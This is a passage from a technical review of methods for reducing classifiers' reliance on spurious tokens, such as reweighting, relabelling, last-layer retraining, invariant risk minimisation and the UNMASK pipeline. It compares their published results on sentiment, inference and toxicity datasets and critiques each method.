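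CoDeNet handles keywords separately, at prediction time. It runs the main classifier on the full text, a fully masked version, and a version with only the keywords visible. It then subtracts multiples of the second and third outputs from the first, with the multiples chosen on validation data. The method shows how much of a prediction comes from keywords alone, but it makes prediction take about three times as long.

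The experiments used DepressionEMO, a set of Reddit posts labelled with eight emotions, and BDI-Sen, a set of sentences labelled with 21 symptoms. The baselines included logistic regression, support vector machines, boosted decision trees and several versions of BERT. These are the macro F1 scores in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Base model | DepressionEMO, ordinary | DepressionEMO, CoDeNet | BDI-Sen, ordinary | BDI-Sen, CoDeNet |
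|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.63 ± 1.40 | 77.79 ± 1.40 | 54.37 ± 5.98 | 60.94 ± 6.39 |
| BERT-large | 75.34 ± 1.57 | 76.57 ± 1.47 | 53.26 ± 6.83 | 58.31 ± 6.34 |
| MentalBERT | 73.62 ± 1.45 | 74.63 ± 1.52 | 59.97 ± 6.45 | 57.44 ± 5.86 |

BERT-base gained 6.6 points on BDI-Sen, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. MentalBERT, which was pretrained on mental health texts, lost 2.5 points on the same dataset, despite the paper's claim that CoDeNet improved every model on both datasets.

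In a separate test with BERT, macro F1 on BDI-Sen rose from 55.39% to 60.09% with weighting alone, to 59.68% with only the masked outputs subtracted, and to 62.41% with both. The second model didn't need to be strongly biased to produce these gains. The best results on both datasets came with *q* at 0.1, the lowest value tested, where generalised cross-entropy is close to ordinary cross-entropy. At a *q* of 1, macro F1 on DepressionEMO fell from 77.76% to 64.18%. Since the test texts come from the same sources as the training texts, the gains could also come from better handling of noisy or rare labels, without any change in the classifier's reliance on shortcuts.

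## The case for changing the data or the last layer instead

Masking and up-weighting both keep the training labels and change what the classifier learns from them. Some critics think the labels themselves are the problem. Others think ordinary training already gives a classifier the features it needs, and that only its last layer uses them badly.

### Correcting the labels

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested whether debiasing methods that had worked on natural language inference also work on detecting toxic language. They used 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them labelled toxic, and fine-tuned RoBERTa. One method was a variant of the product of experts that learns how much weight to give the biased model on each tweet. The biased model's only inputs were counts of suspect words.

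The other methods filtered the data and trained on a third of it. AFLite discards examples that simple classifiers predict correctly. A second filter sorts examples by how the model's confidence in the correct label develops during training, which yields "hard", "ambiguous" and "easy" subsets. The table gives accuracy and false positive rates in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy | False positives, harmless identity words | False positives, swear words |
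|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.21 | 10.24 | 64.72 |
| Product of experts, swear words | 89.65 | 13.99 | 43.74 |
| Product of experts, all suspect words | 90.44 | 11.15 | 44.55 |
| Random third | 94.07 | 9.33 | 67.15 |
| AFLite | 93.86 | 11.26 | 67.97 |
| Ambiguous third | 94.33 | 7.39 | 64.39 |
| Hard third | 94.50 | 6.26 | 61.95 |
| Easy third | 94.00 | 5.92 | 60.33 |

The product of experts made RoBERTa much less likely to flag harmless swearing, but it lowered accuracy by about four points and didn't help with identity words. The identity-word result isn't quite a fair test of the method, because only 4% of the training tweets contain such words and a biased model given only those words was too inaccurate to use.

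Training on the hard third worked fairly well for identity words. Surprisingly, the classifier trained on the easy third flagged fewer harmless tweets, even though swear words correlate more strongly with toxicity in that third (0.77) than in the full data (0.67). The strength of the correlation in the data evidently doesn't determine how biased the classifier will be.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the false positive rate for slurs and other possibly offensive identity terms, which stayed at 85.71% under most methods. The reported rates are consistent with a sample of just 14 harmless tweets, so we can learn very little from them.

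Dialect was harder to deal with. Classifiers tend to flag tweets in African American English (AAE) because annotators, who saw each tweet out of context, had labelled many of them toxic. No list of words captures a dialect, so the biased model used the output of a dialect detector instead. Zhou and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 12,000 tweets whose authors had reported their race:

| Training | False positives on AAE tweets | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors |
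|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.84 | 7.24 | 12.61 |
| Product of experts, dialect | 16.07 | 7.50 | 12.55 |
| Hard third | 13.71 | 6.36 | 11.67 |
| Relabelled data | 12.69 | 6.93 | 10.60 |

The last row shows their alternative. They gave GPT-3, a large language model, four example translations and had it rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. They then changed the label from toxic to non-toxic whenever a classifier judged the translation harmless, which affected 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic. Relabelling produced the lowest false positive rate and narrowed the gap between the two groups of authors from 5.4 to 3.7 points, but F1 fell by 0.7 points.

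Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling is more effective than debiasing a model trained on biased labels. Their figures support this for dialect, though relabelling gives a false positive rate only one point lower than training on the hard third of the data. They did not try relabelling on identity words or swear words, and their procedure wouldn't work there, since swapping the group a tweet names can change its meaning.

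The new labels are also doubtful. Three of the researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with 84% on average. GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE, and its translations sometimes removed vulgarity along with dialect, which made tweets look milder than they were. Every change was from toxic to non-toxic, so a classifier trained on the new labels would probably flag fewer AAE tweets whether or not the changes were right. The paper doesn't report recall on toxic AAE tweets, which would help settle this. Zhou and colleagues present the procedure as a proof of concept, warn against using it in practice, and recommend recruiting AAE speakers as annotators.

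Their more general point still holds despite these doubts. In one test-set tweet, the writer wishes they weren't so annoying. The tweet is labeled "abusive", apparently because it contains "piss". Masking the word would not change the label, and a method that up-weights errors might give a tweet like this extra weight in training.

### Balancing the data with weights

If the labels are right but unevenly distributed, one could weight the examples until no word predicts a label. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, did this for thousands of words at once, then checked whether models trained with those weights were still biased.

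They gave each training example *i* a weight *q*ᵢ, chosen so that for every word and every label, as nearly as possible,

Σ *q*ᵢ (examples with the word and the label) / Σ *q*ᵢ (examples with the word) = 1 / (number of labels)

In SNLI, 2,368 training pairs that contain "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. Balancing this word alone would require giving each of those 13 pairs the weight of 364 contradictions. The full problem is much harder because the same weights have to balance all 3,866 words that occur at least 100 times.

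The weights could not achieve exact balance, but they reduced the average deviation from it on three of four datasets: from 0.057 to 0.040 on SNLI, from 0.154 to 0.047 on QQP, and from 0.042 to 0.012 on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. On MNLI the deviation was initially only 0.022, and the weights increased it.

To measure bias in the models, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label. They split the test examples containing these words into two sets, one with the word's usual label and one with a different label. A model that doesn't rely on the words should be equally accurate on both sets. A *permutation test* shuffles the correct and incorrect answers between the sets and gives the probability (the *p*-value) that chance alone would make the usual-label set at least as accurate as it was.

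After ordinary training, the *p*-values for RoBERTa were at most 2.2 × 10⁻²³ on SNLI and 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ on QQP. Training with the weights raised them, but only to at most 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is still very strong evidence of bias. On QNLI, the evidence was weak after ordinary training and disappeared with the weights, which gave *p*-values between 0.26 and 0.76. Small networks trained from scratch on the weighted data were biased on all three datasets, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

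Serrano and colleagues don't report the size of the gap in accuracy, and a *p*-value measures only the strength of the evidence that a gap exists. The weights may have shrunk the gap considerably. Pairs with unusual labels may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the word.

They suggest two explanations that matter for any method that weights examples. First, weights don't add variety to the training data. Up-weighting the 10 negative Spielberg reviews tenfold balances the name across the two labels, but the classifier still trains on only 10 different negative reviews that mention him, compared with 100 positive ones.

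Second, balancing individual words can make phrases less balanced. Suppose "Spielberg film" occurs in five positive and five negative reviews, so that it doesn't predict the label. After the tenfold up-weighting, the positive reviews containing it have a total weight of 5 and the negative ones 50, which makes the phrase a strong sign of a negative review. Serrano and colleagues found this effect in a random sample of 200 two-word phrases per dataset, where the average deviation grew from 0.059 to 0.122 on SNLI, from 0.134 to 0.173 on QNLI and from 0.215 to 0.224 on QQP.

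Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and LWBC all reweight examples or repeat them, which has the same effect, but Serrano and colleagues tested none of these methods. LWBC recalculates its weights as the main classifier changes, so it might correct a new shortcut that its own weights had created, but this would have to be shown on text. Their finding is equally a problem for people who want to fix the data, since reweighting is one way to do that. It doesn't count against correcting labels or collecting more varied examples.

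### Keeping the effect a word should have

Masking aims to remove a word's influence. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) argues that this is often the wrong goal. In its example, a film review contains a rating such as "8/10". The rating misleads a classifier if the review is otherwise hostile, but when the text is ambiguous it is good evidence that the reviewer liked the film, and a classifier that ignores it will make avoidable errors.

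They propose to estimate a word's effect and train the classifier to match it. The effect is the average change in the label when the word is added and the rest of the text stays the same. This differs from a correlation. In the running example, 91% of reviews with "Spielberg" are positive, compared with 45% of those without it, but all or most of that 46-point difference may come from other things the reviews say.

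The estimate has two parts:

effect = average of [*g*(*X*, 1) − *g*(*X*, 0)] + average of α(*Z*) × [*Y* − *g*(*Z*)]

Here *X* is the rest of the text, 1 or 0 shows whether the word is present, *Z* is the text as written, *Y* is its label and *g* is a trained classifier. The first part measures how much the classifier's prediction changes when the word is added. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, this measurement is too high, and the second part corrects it using the classifier's errors.

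The usual α is 1/*P* if the text contains the word and −1/(1 − *P*) if it doesn't, where *P* is the probability that such a text would contain the word. A text where "kill" is unexpected therefore counts for more than one where it appears among other violent words, which helps separate the word's effect from that of the words it usually appears with. But when *P* is 0.01, a text that contains the word has an α of 100, and a few such texts can dominate the result. Bansal and Sharma instead train a network to produce α directly, by minimising the average of α(*Z*)² − 2[α(*X*, 1) − α(*X*, 0)]. In one test on comments with an artificial word whose true effect was 50 points, their estimate was off by 1.5 points, compared with 17.4 for the uncorrected estimate and 31.4 for the usual α.

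They then add copies of the training texts with the word inserted or removed. The larger the estimated effect, the more likely it is that a copy gets a different label from the original. For high ratings in IMDB reviews, the uncorrected estimate was 72 points and the corrected one 53. These are the accuracies of BERT on those reviews, in per cent:

| Training | All reviews | Average of four groups | Negative reviews with a high rating |
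|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.98 | 56.25 | 5.82 |
| Rating removed from the text | 78.71 | 76.83 | 79.37 |
| Target effect of zero | 89.33 | 68.00 | 33.33 |
| Estimated effect | 89.38 | 63.36 | 15.34 |

Removing the rating lowered the overall score by ten points, so the rating carries useful information, at least on test data where it agrees with the label about 90% of the time. But a target of zero did as well as the estimated effect overall and better on the groups, so the paper's leading example doesn't favour its method. On comments containing "kill", the estimated effect beat zero by less than a point on both measures.

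An estimate based on biased labels also preserves their bias. In CivilComments, "gay" raised the chance of a toxic label by 22 points, more than "racist" (15) or "hate" (6). Bansal and Sharma take this as a sign of annotator bias and say that a developer can set the target to zero for fairness. So their argument is an objection to masking words such as "genocide", which Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators classed as spurious, but not to masking "gay" or "muslim".

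### Deep feature reweighting

A neural classifier consists of an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers called features, and a last layer, which adds them up with different weights to give each class a score. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argues that ordinary training usually produces good features even when the classifier relies on a shortcut, and that only the last layer's weights are wrong.

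Some of the evidence comes from pictures of birds in which the background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. An ordinarily trained network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when a plain grey background replaced the original. Even a network trained on images where the background always matched improved from 38.4% to 94%, so both networks had learned to recognise the birds.

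Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), therefore keeps the encoder:

1. Train the whole classifier in the ordinary way, then discard its last layer.
2. Take held-out examples grouped by label and spurious attribute. Keep all of the smallest group and draw equally many from each of the others.
3. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
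4. Repeat with ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

If the held-out data looked like the 1,000 film reviews, the smallest group would be the 10 negative reviews that mention Spielberg, so a balanced set would have 40 reviews, 10 from each of the four groups. Half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews would mention him, so giving his name weight would no longer help.

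Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR with BERT on two text datasets:

| Method | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| DFR | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |

On MNLI, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by almost nine points and lowered average accuracy by less than one, a better tradeoff than Just Train Twice's. On CivilComments, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy, but it beat group DRO by only 0.2 points and Just Train Twice by only 0.8, and its average accuracy was the lowest.

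LWBC's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 61.1%, and varied widely, when its frozen backbone had been trained with the biased hair-colour labels. DFR reached 88.3% on the same task with an encoder trained on those labels. The networks differ in size, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the useful features can survive biased training and that finding them requires a balanced set.

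In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. So they refit a classifier on selected features from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Invariant risk minimisation

DFR requires a group label for each held-out example. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) doesn't need group labels, but it needs training data from at least two sources, called environments. The shortcut must be stronger in one environment than in another, while the real relation between text and class label stays the same. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested how well IRM handles shortcuts of different origins.

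The training loss is

*L* = Σ(*e*) [ *R*(*e*) + λ *D*(*e*)² ]

where *R*(*e*) is the average loss in environment *e*. *D*(*e*) is the rate at which that loss would change if one multiplied all the classifier's scores by a number slightly above one. If *D* is zero, the scores are neither too bold nor too timid for that environment.

Suppose two equally large collections of reviews mention Spielberg, and 70% are positive in the first and 90% in the second. Ordinary training on the name alone would give every review a 0.8 probability of being positive. That is too confident for the first collection and not confident enough for the second, so *D* is 0.14 in the first and −0.14 in the second. Using the name lowers the summed loss from 1.39 to 1.00 but, with λ at 100, adds a penalty of 3.84, so the total is lower if the classifier ignores the name. If both collections were 80% positive, there would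 be no penalty, and IRM would learn the shortcut as ordinary training does.

Grunenwald and colleagues used a frozen DistilBERT and trained only the last layer. The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, the topic of a news article, and whether a film description belonged to a thriller or a romance. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- **Label-generated:** they inserted words such as "moon" and "sun" that mostly matched the label.
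- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word.
- **Selection bias:** they chose texts so that, for example, long descriptions were mostly romances.

In the test data, they reversed each shortcut. The cells show accuracy in per cent, first with ordinary training and then with IRM:

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
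| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, though in-distribution accuracy fell by 2.2 to 11.7 points. But the results for confounding are unreliable. In the appendix's experiments for choosing λ, ordinary training beat IRM on confounding for every dataset and noise level, although Grunenwald and colleagues write in the text that IRM always won. They also chose λ by accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, which a developer who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't do.

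IRM also helped with a naturally occurring shortcut, the association between gender and profession in short biographies. The two training environments followed the typical pattern in 99% and 80% of cases, and the test data reversed it. Average accuracy across ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, the pair with the most similar biographies, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance.

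Actor names in film reviews were the hardest case. "Morgan Freeman" appeared mostly in positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" in negative ones, and DistilBERT may already have had associations with both. Misleading names lowered accuracy by 18.6 points after ordinary training and by 14.6 with λ at 10. A λ of 100 reduced this loss to 4.9 points, but accuracy over all test conditions fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. The 4.9 also understates the remaining problem, because it averages a loss of 14.8 points on negative reviews with a gain of 5.1 on positive ones. On positive reviews, the classifier had started to treat the names as evidence of the opposite sentiment to the one they usually accompanied.

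The paper names two situations in which IRM should fail even in theory. In the first, the real relation between the text's content and the label changes between environments. In the second, the share of each label changes between environments in a task such as sentiment classification, where the writer's opinion shapes the words. The second may be common, because ordinary collections of reviews often differ in the share that are positive.

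### What the alternatives require

Defenders of masking and committees can reply that each of these alternatives needs something a developer may not have. Relabelling requires people who understand the dialect or group in question. DFR requires a held-out set with enough bias-conflicting examples and a group label on each. IRM requires environments that expose the shortcut, and Grunenwald and colleagues note that earlier work got little benefit from using MNLI's genres as environments. Crowd workers who negate sentences to contradict them probably do so in every genre. Masking, by comparison, needed two people to judge 200 tokens, and LWBC trains without any information about the bias.

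The reply is weaker against DFR than it looks. A developer who has the word list that masking needs can search labelled texts for the listed words and group the texts by whether they contain one, which is how the MNLI groups for negation work. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK builds the groups automatically. Kirichenko and colleagues add that almost all methods, including those that train without group labels, use such labels to choose their settings, as LWBC did on CelebA. They think anyone who has the labels should use them to train a better model.

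A developer without a word list, group labels or suitable environments can still train an auxiliary model. This requires only the original labels, but Zhou and colleagues distrust those labels.

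## Can the spurious tokens be identified?

Masking works only if the developer can tell which tokens are spurious. This requires knowing that a token correlates with a label, that the correlation is spurious, and that the trained classifier uses it. "Masterpiece" correlates with positive reviews, but the correlation isn't spurious, so a classifier should use it. A director's name may correlate with them spuriously, but if the classifier hasn't learned the correlation, masking the name achieves nothing.

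It is easy to show that a word correlates with a label, but neither the correlation nor a high PMI shows that the word justifies the label. For example, 100 of the 110 reviews that mention Spielberg are positive. If his name had nothing to do with the label, we would expect about 55, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The actual count is 8.6 standard deviations higher, so the correlation is not a coincidence.

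### Is every predictive word an artifact?

One answer is that every correlation between a label and a low-level feature is spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defend this position in *Competency Problems*, and Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023) summarise it this way in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*. The argument is that when a task requires understanding language, no single word settles the label, because the context can always reverse it, as in "hardly a masterpiece". In a dataset without artifacts, knowing one word would therefore reveal nothing about the label. Serrano and colleagues aimed for this when they weighted examples to balance thousands of words.

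Under this view, annotators don't have to decide whether "genocide" is relevant to hate speech. But it also removes the distinction between authentic and spurious tokens, so a developer can't use it to choose what to mask. A list based on it would include "masterpiece", "enjoyable" and "failure".

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) reply in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that some of these features are necessary for the label but not sufficient. A feature is necessary if changing it would change the label, and sufficient if adding it would produce the label. "Spielberg" is neither, while "not" is necessary in many sentences but almost never sufficient.

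Masking a token can remove part of a sentence's meaning along with the shortcut. Suppose the training data contain 60 negative reviews like "The film is not good" and 20 positive ones like "The film is not bad", so that 75% of the sentences with "not" are negative. Gardner and colleagues would call this an artifact, with some reason, because a classifier that counts "not" as negative will mislabel "The film is not bad". But once "not" is masked, nobody can tell whether the first review said "not good" or "very good".

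If "not" is the only word on the list, the reserved token always replaces "not", and the classifier can learn that the token reverses "good". But real reviews contain "not" itself, and fine-tuning has taught the classifier nothing about that word. If the list also includes "Spielberg", the token sometimes replaces one word and sometimes the other, so the classifier can't reliably learn even what the token does to "good". Adding 40 more sentences like "The film is not bad" would be a better remedy, because it removes the correlation and keeps the word.

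Although Gardner and colleagues are right that the correlation can mislead, this is no reason to erase the word, as Joshi and colleagues rightly reply. Joshi and colleagues' point matters more for masking, but it is hard to turn into a way to detect spurious tokens. Zhang and colleagues object that measuring sufficiency as Joshi and colleagues define it requires an unbiased classifier, which is what the developer is trying to build. They also cite a third position, from Eisenstein (2022), that such correlations arise naturally in most classification tasks and that finding the harmful ones requires knowledge of the subject.

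### Three ways to detect spurious tokens

Wang and Culotta look for evidence in the sentences themselves. For each sentence that contains a word, they take the five words on either side and search the data for the most similar context without that word. They then compare the labels:

τ = average of (*y* − *y*\*)

Here *y* is the label of the original sentence and *y*\* is the label of its match, where 1 means positive and −1 means negative. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence. Its match has "rare" instead of "refreshing" and comes from a negative sentence, so the difference is 2. "Under the direction of Spielberg" matches "under the direction of Kevin", and both sentences are positive, so the difference is 0.

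The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the matches. If every Spielberg review had a match that expressed the same opinion, τ would be 0. If the matches were random draws from the 890 other reviews, τ would be 0.92, the same as the original correlation. Wang and Culotta therefore combine τ with measures of how close the matches are, and train a small classifier on words that people have labelled as spurious or genuine.

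Each dataset had between 113 and 264 labelled words. The AUC for telling spurious words from genuine ones ranged from 0.66 on Kindle book reviews to 0.82 on toxic comments. When the labelled words came from a different dataset, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74, so a developer can reuse the labels to some extent. These scores are useful for deciding which words to check first, but too low for masking words without a human check. For example, one version of the method listed "intelligent" among the five film-review words most likely to be spurious. The two annotators, by contrast, agreed on about 96% of the words.

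A second approach compares datasets for the same task. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, measure how much each token contributes to a model's predictions on each dataset. A director's name might matter in film reviews but not in reviews of kitchen equipment. This avoids having to label words, but Ravuru and Srivastava point out that it works only if the shortcut is missing from at least one of the datasets. Datasets that share an annotation procedure, as SNLI and MNLI do, rarely meet that condition.

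Chew and colleagues identify spurious words without labelled words or a second dataset. Their score is based on their finding that fine-tuning on biased data moves a spurious word next to words that genuinely express the label. They take the word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, use a classifier to predict a label for each neighbour, and average the change in the predicted probability. "Excellent" should score low because its neighbours were already positive before fine-tuning.

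The score worked well in an experiment with a planted bias. "Movie", which occurred only in negative reviews, scored 67.4, compared with 0.09 when the training data were unbiased. "Film", which had no planted bias, scored 0.03 in both cases. The same drift occurs when no bias is planted. In the film-review dataset SST-2, the neighbours of "Spielberg" changed from "Spiegel" and "Rosenberg" to "exquisite" and "remarkable". In a set of online comments, the neighbours of "Canada" changed from "Spain" and "Australia" to "hypocrisy" and "ridiculous".

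There is also some evidence that this drift is part of how the shortcut works. Chew and colleagues trained a model on data with the planted bias and penalised changes to its parameters, which kept "movie" closer to its original neighbours. Accuracy on unbiased reviews containing "book" or "movie" rose from 53.3% to 91.3%, while accuracy on biased test data fell only from 95.7% to 95.3%. Penalising changes to all the parameters can have other effects, so this doesn't isolate the drift as the cause.

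On naturally occurring biases, the detector was much less precise. Three annotators judged whether each high-scoring token was causally related to the label:

| Detector | What it needs | How well it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Culotta | Labelled words | AUC of 0.66 to 0.82 |
| Wang, Sridhar and colleagues | Several datasets for the same task | 40% of the top 10 and 32% of the top 50 spurious, on SST-2 |
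| Chew and colleagues | The model before and after fine-tuning | 60% of the top 10 and 53% of the top 50 spurious, on SST-2 |

The AUC and the percentages measure different things, so only the last two rows can be compared. Chew and colleagues report both rows, which differ by two words on the top 10. About half of the tokens their method finds would be wrong to mask, at least by the annotators' standard.

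That standard is itself doubtful, because the tokens that annotators confirmed as spurious in SST-2 include "not" and "problem". The annotators judged whether each word on its own is related to the label, and "not" on its own isn't. Joshi and colleagues warned about this case, and a developer who masked every confirmed token would make the mistake of masking "not".

### UNMASK

The four-stage UNMASK system looks for rules instead of single words, and separately tests whether a classifier uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for natural language inference (MNLI) and toxic comment detection (CivilComments).

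1. **Proposing rules.** GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code.
2. **Statistical replication.** Each rule has to predict a label on 70% of the sample, after a correction for the large number of tests, and again on the other 30%. UNMASK removes near-duplicates and keeps the ten rules with the best combined score for strength, precision and coverage.
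3. **Causal verification.** GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without knowing what it should be. If the classifier's probability for the label that the rule predicts falls by more than three points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the classifier counts as using the pattern.
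4. **Debiasing.** The rules sort the training examples into groups by label and presence of the pattern, which deep feature reweighting (DFR) can then balance.

The statistical stage measures the strength of an association by its *odds ratio*. Among reviews that mention Spielberg, the odds of a positive label are 100 to 10, or 10. Among the others, they are 400 to 490, or 0.82. The odds ratio is 10 divided by 0.82, or about 12. A ratio of 1 would mean no association, and UNMASK requires at least 1.5.

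For MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 rules, from which the pipeline selected these ten. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over three runs, and appear to be those of BERT:

| Rule | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Change after removal | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
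| Overlap above 40% of all the words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolutes such as "all" and "none" in opposition | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
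| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

UNMASK verified nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa. It rediscovered word overlap and negation without anyone specifying them in advance. Of the nine rules, three are versions of word overlap and five concern negation or absolute words, so they aren't nine separate shortcuts. The edits also remove all the patterns present in an example at once, so each figure is an upper limit on what one rule contributes.

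Ravuru and Srivastava argue that the last row shows why correlation and use need separate tests, because the rule with the highest odds ratio is the one that neither model uses. The evidence that neither model uses it is thin. The average fall of 7.4 points was about as large as for negation, but UNMASK found only 27 suitable examples for the rule, too few to rule out chance. The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are more convincing, particularly for "there" with "no", where RoBERTa's average change over 78 examples was close to zero.

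The edits are mostly sound, since a human reviewer checked 100 of them and found that 94 had kept the correct label. But the paper's illustration shows how hard it is to remove negation from a contradiction. The premise describes temples in Nepal, and the original hypothesis denies that Hindu or Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version says the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown", so it still contains negation, in words the rule's code doesn't list. If BERT treats "cannot" much like "not", such edits make its reliance on negation look smaller than it is. Other edits may make it look larger by changing more than the pattern. It would help to compare them with edits of similar size that leave the pattern in place.

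#### Use is not the same as spuriousness

On sentiment classification, UNMASK found no rule that BERT used. All ten rules it selected for each of two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, listed opinion words or phrases, such as "terrible" or "excellent". Only five of the SST-2 rules and eight of the IMDB rules occurred often enough to test. Removing the words while keeping the opinion changed the prediction by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava see this as verification working properly, since the task is about opinion words.

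That conclusion goes too far. If the classifier responds to the opinion in a review, its prediction should stay the same when "terrible" is replaced with another way of condemning the film. The test therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on these particular words, but it doesn't show whether they are spurious. It also doesn't show whether BERT relies on names like "Spielberg", because no rule of that kind was tested. BERT could still use several such shortcuts on the same reviews.

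On CivilComments, by contrast, all ten rules passed. The one with the largest effect was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing them cut BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators rightly classed "idiots" as authentic. UNMASK's causal stage tests whether a classifier uses a pattern, and only the instructions to GPT-4o address whether the pattern is irrelevant to the task. A person would still have to read the ten rules before masking anything, though that is much less work than judging 200 tokens.

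#### Debiasing with the rules

Balancing groups is less drastic than masking, so a list that mixes insults and identity words may do less harm when used for balancing. On CivilComments, balancing UNMASK's groups with DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. UNMASK used no identity labels, though its rules covered only six of the eight identities, missing "male" and "female".

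For BERT, Ravuru and Srivastava used the nine rules that also passed a stricter test, in which the edit removes one pattern and keeps the others. Worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with all ten rules, so dropping the one that failed added about one point, less than the standard deviation between runs.

The same recipe failed on MNLI. Retraining BERT's last layer lowered its accuracy on the matched test set by 3.4 points, and worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. The paper attributes this to the frozen encoder, which it says leaves too little room to correct patterns spread over three labels. But Kirichenko and colleagues improved BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI with a frozen encoder and hand-made negation groups, so freezing the encoder can't fully explain the failure. They fitted the last layer to held-out examples, whereas UNMASK takes its groups from the training data, and this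 difference may also have contributed.

A product of experts that also weights examples by group gave the best result on HANS. With it, BERT reached 65.0%, 12.6 points higher than with ordinary training, and RoBERTa reached 78.6%. Retraining all of BERT on the balanced groups gave only 56.8%.

#### Comparison with simpler searches

Is the elaborate search worth it? Ravuru and Srivastava compared it with simpler ways of finding features on CivilComments, using DFR on BERT each time:

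| Source of the features | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 92.6 |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8 ± 6.9 | 90.4 |
| PMI with statistical replication | 68.2 ± 0.9 | 90.5 |
| Language model's proposals, unchecked | 65.1 ± 4.2 | 89.7 |
| UNMASK | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 91.0 |

UNMASK beat the best of the simpler methods by 3.7 points. Statistical replication alone improved on plain PMI by a similar amount and made the results far more stable.

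The PMI words did better only with a product of experts. In that setting, UNMASK's rules shifted BERT's errors from false positives to false negatives. Compared with the average of the three simpler methods, BERT gained up to 6.1 points on harmless comments about an identity and lost up to 5.9 on toxic ones. Averaged over the 16 groups, the methods differed by less than 0.6 points. Neither is simply better, so a developer has to decide whether wrongly flagging harmless comments about a group is a more serious error than missing abuse directed at it.

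On MNLI, it is uncertain how much finding the real shortcut helps. A product of experts based on the ten PMI words, which can't express word overlap, raised BERT's accuracy from 9.5% to 40.1% on HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule fails. UNMASK's rules, which do include overlap, averaged 54.3%, but individual runs ranged from 37.4% to 74.7%, and the PMI figure comes from a single run.

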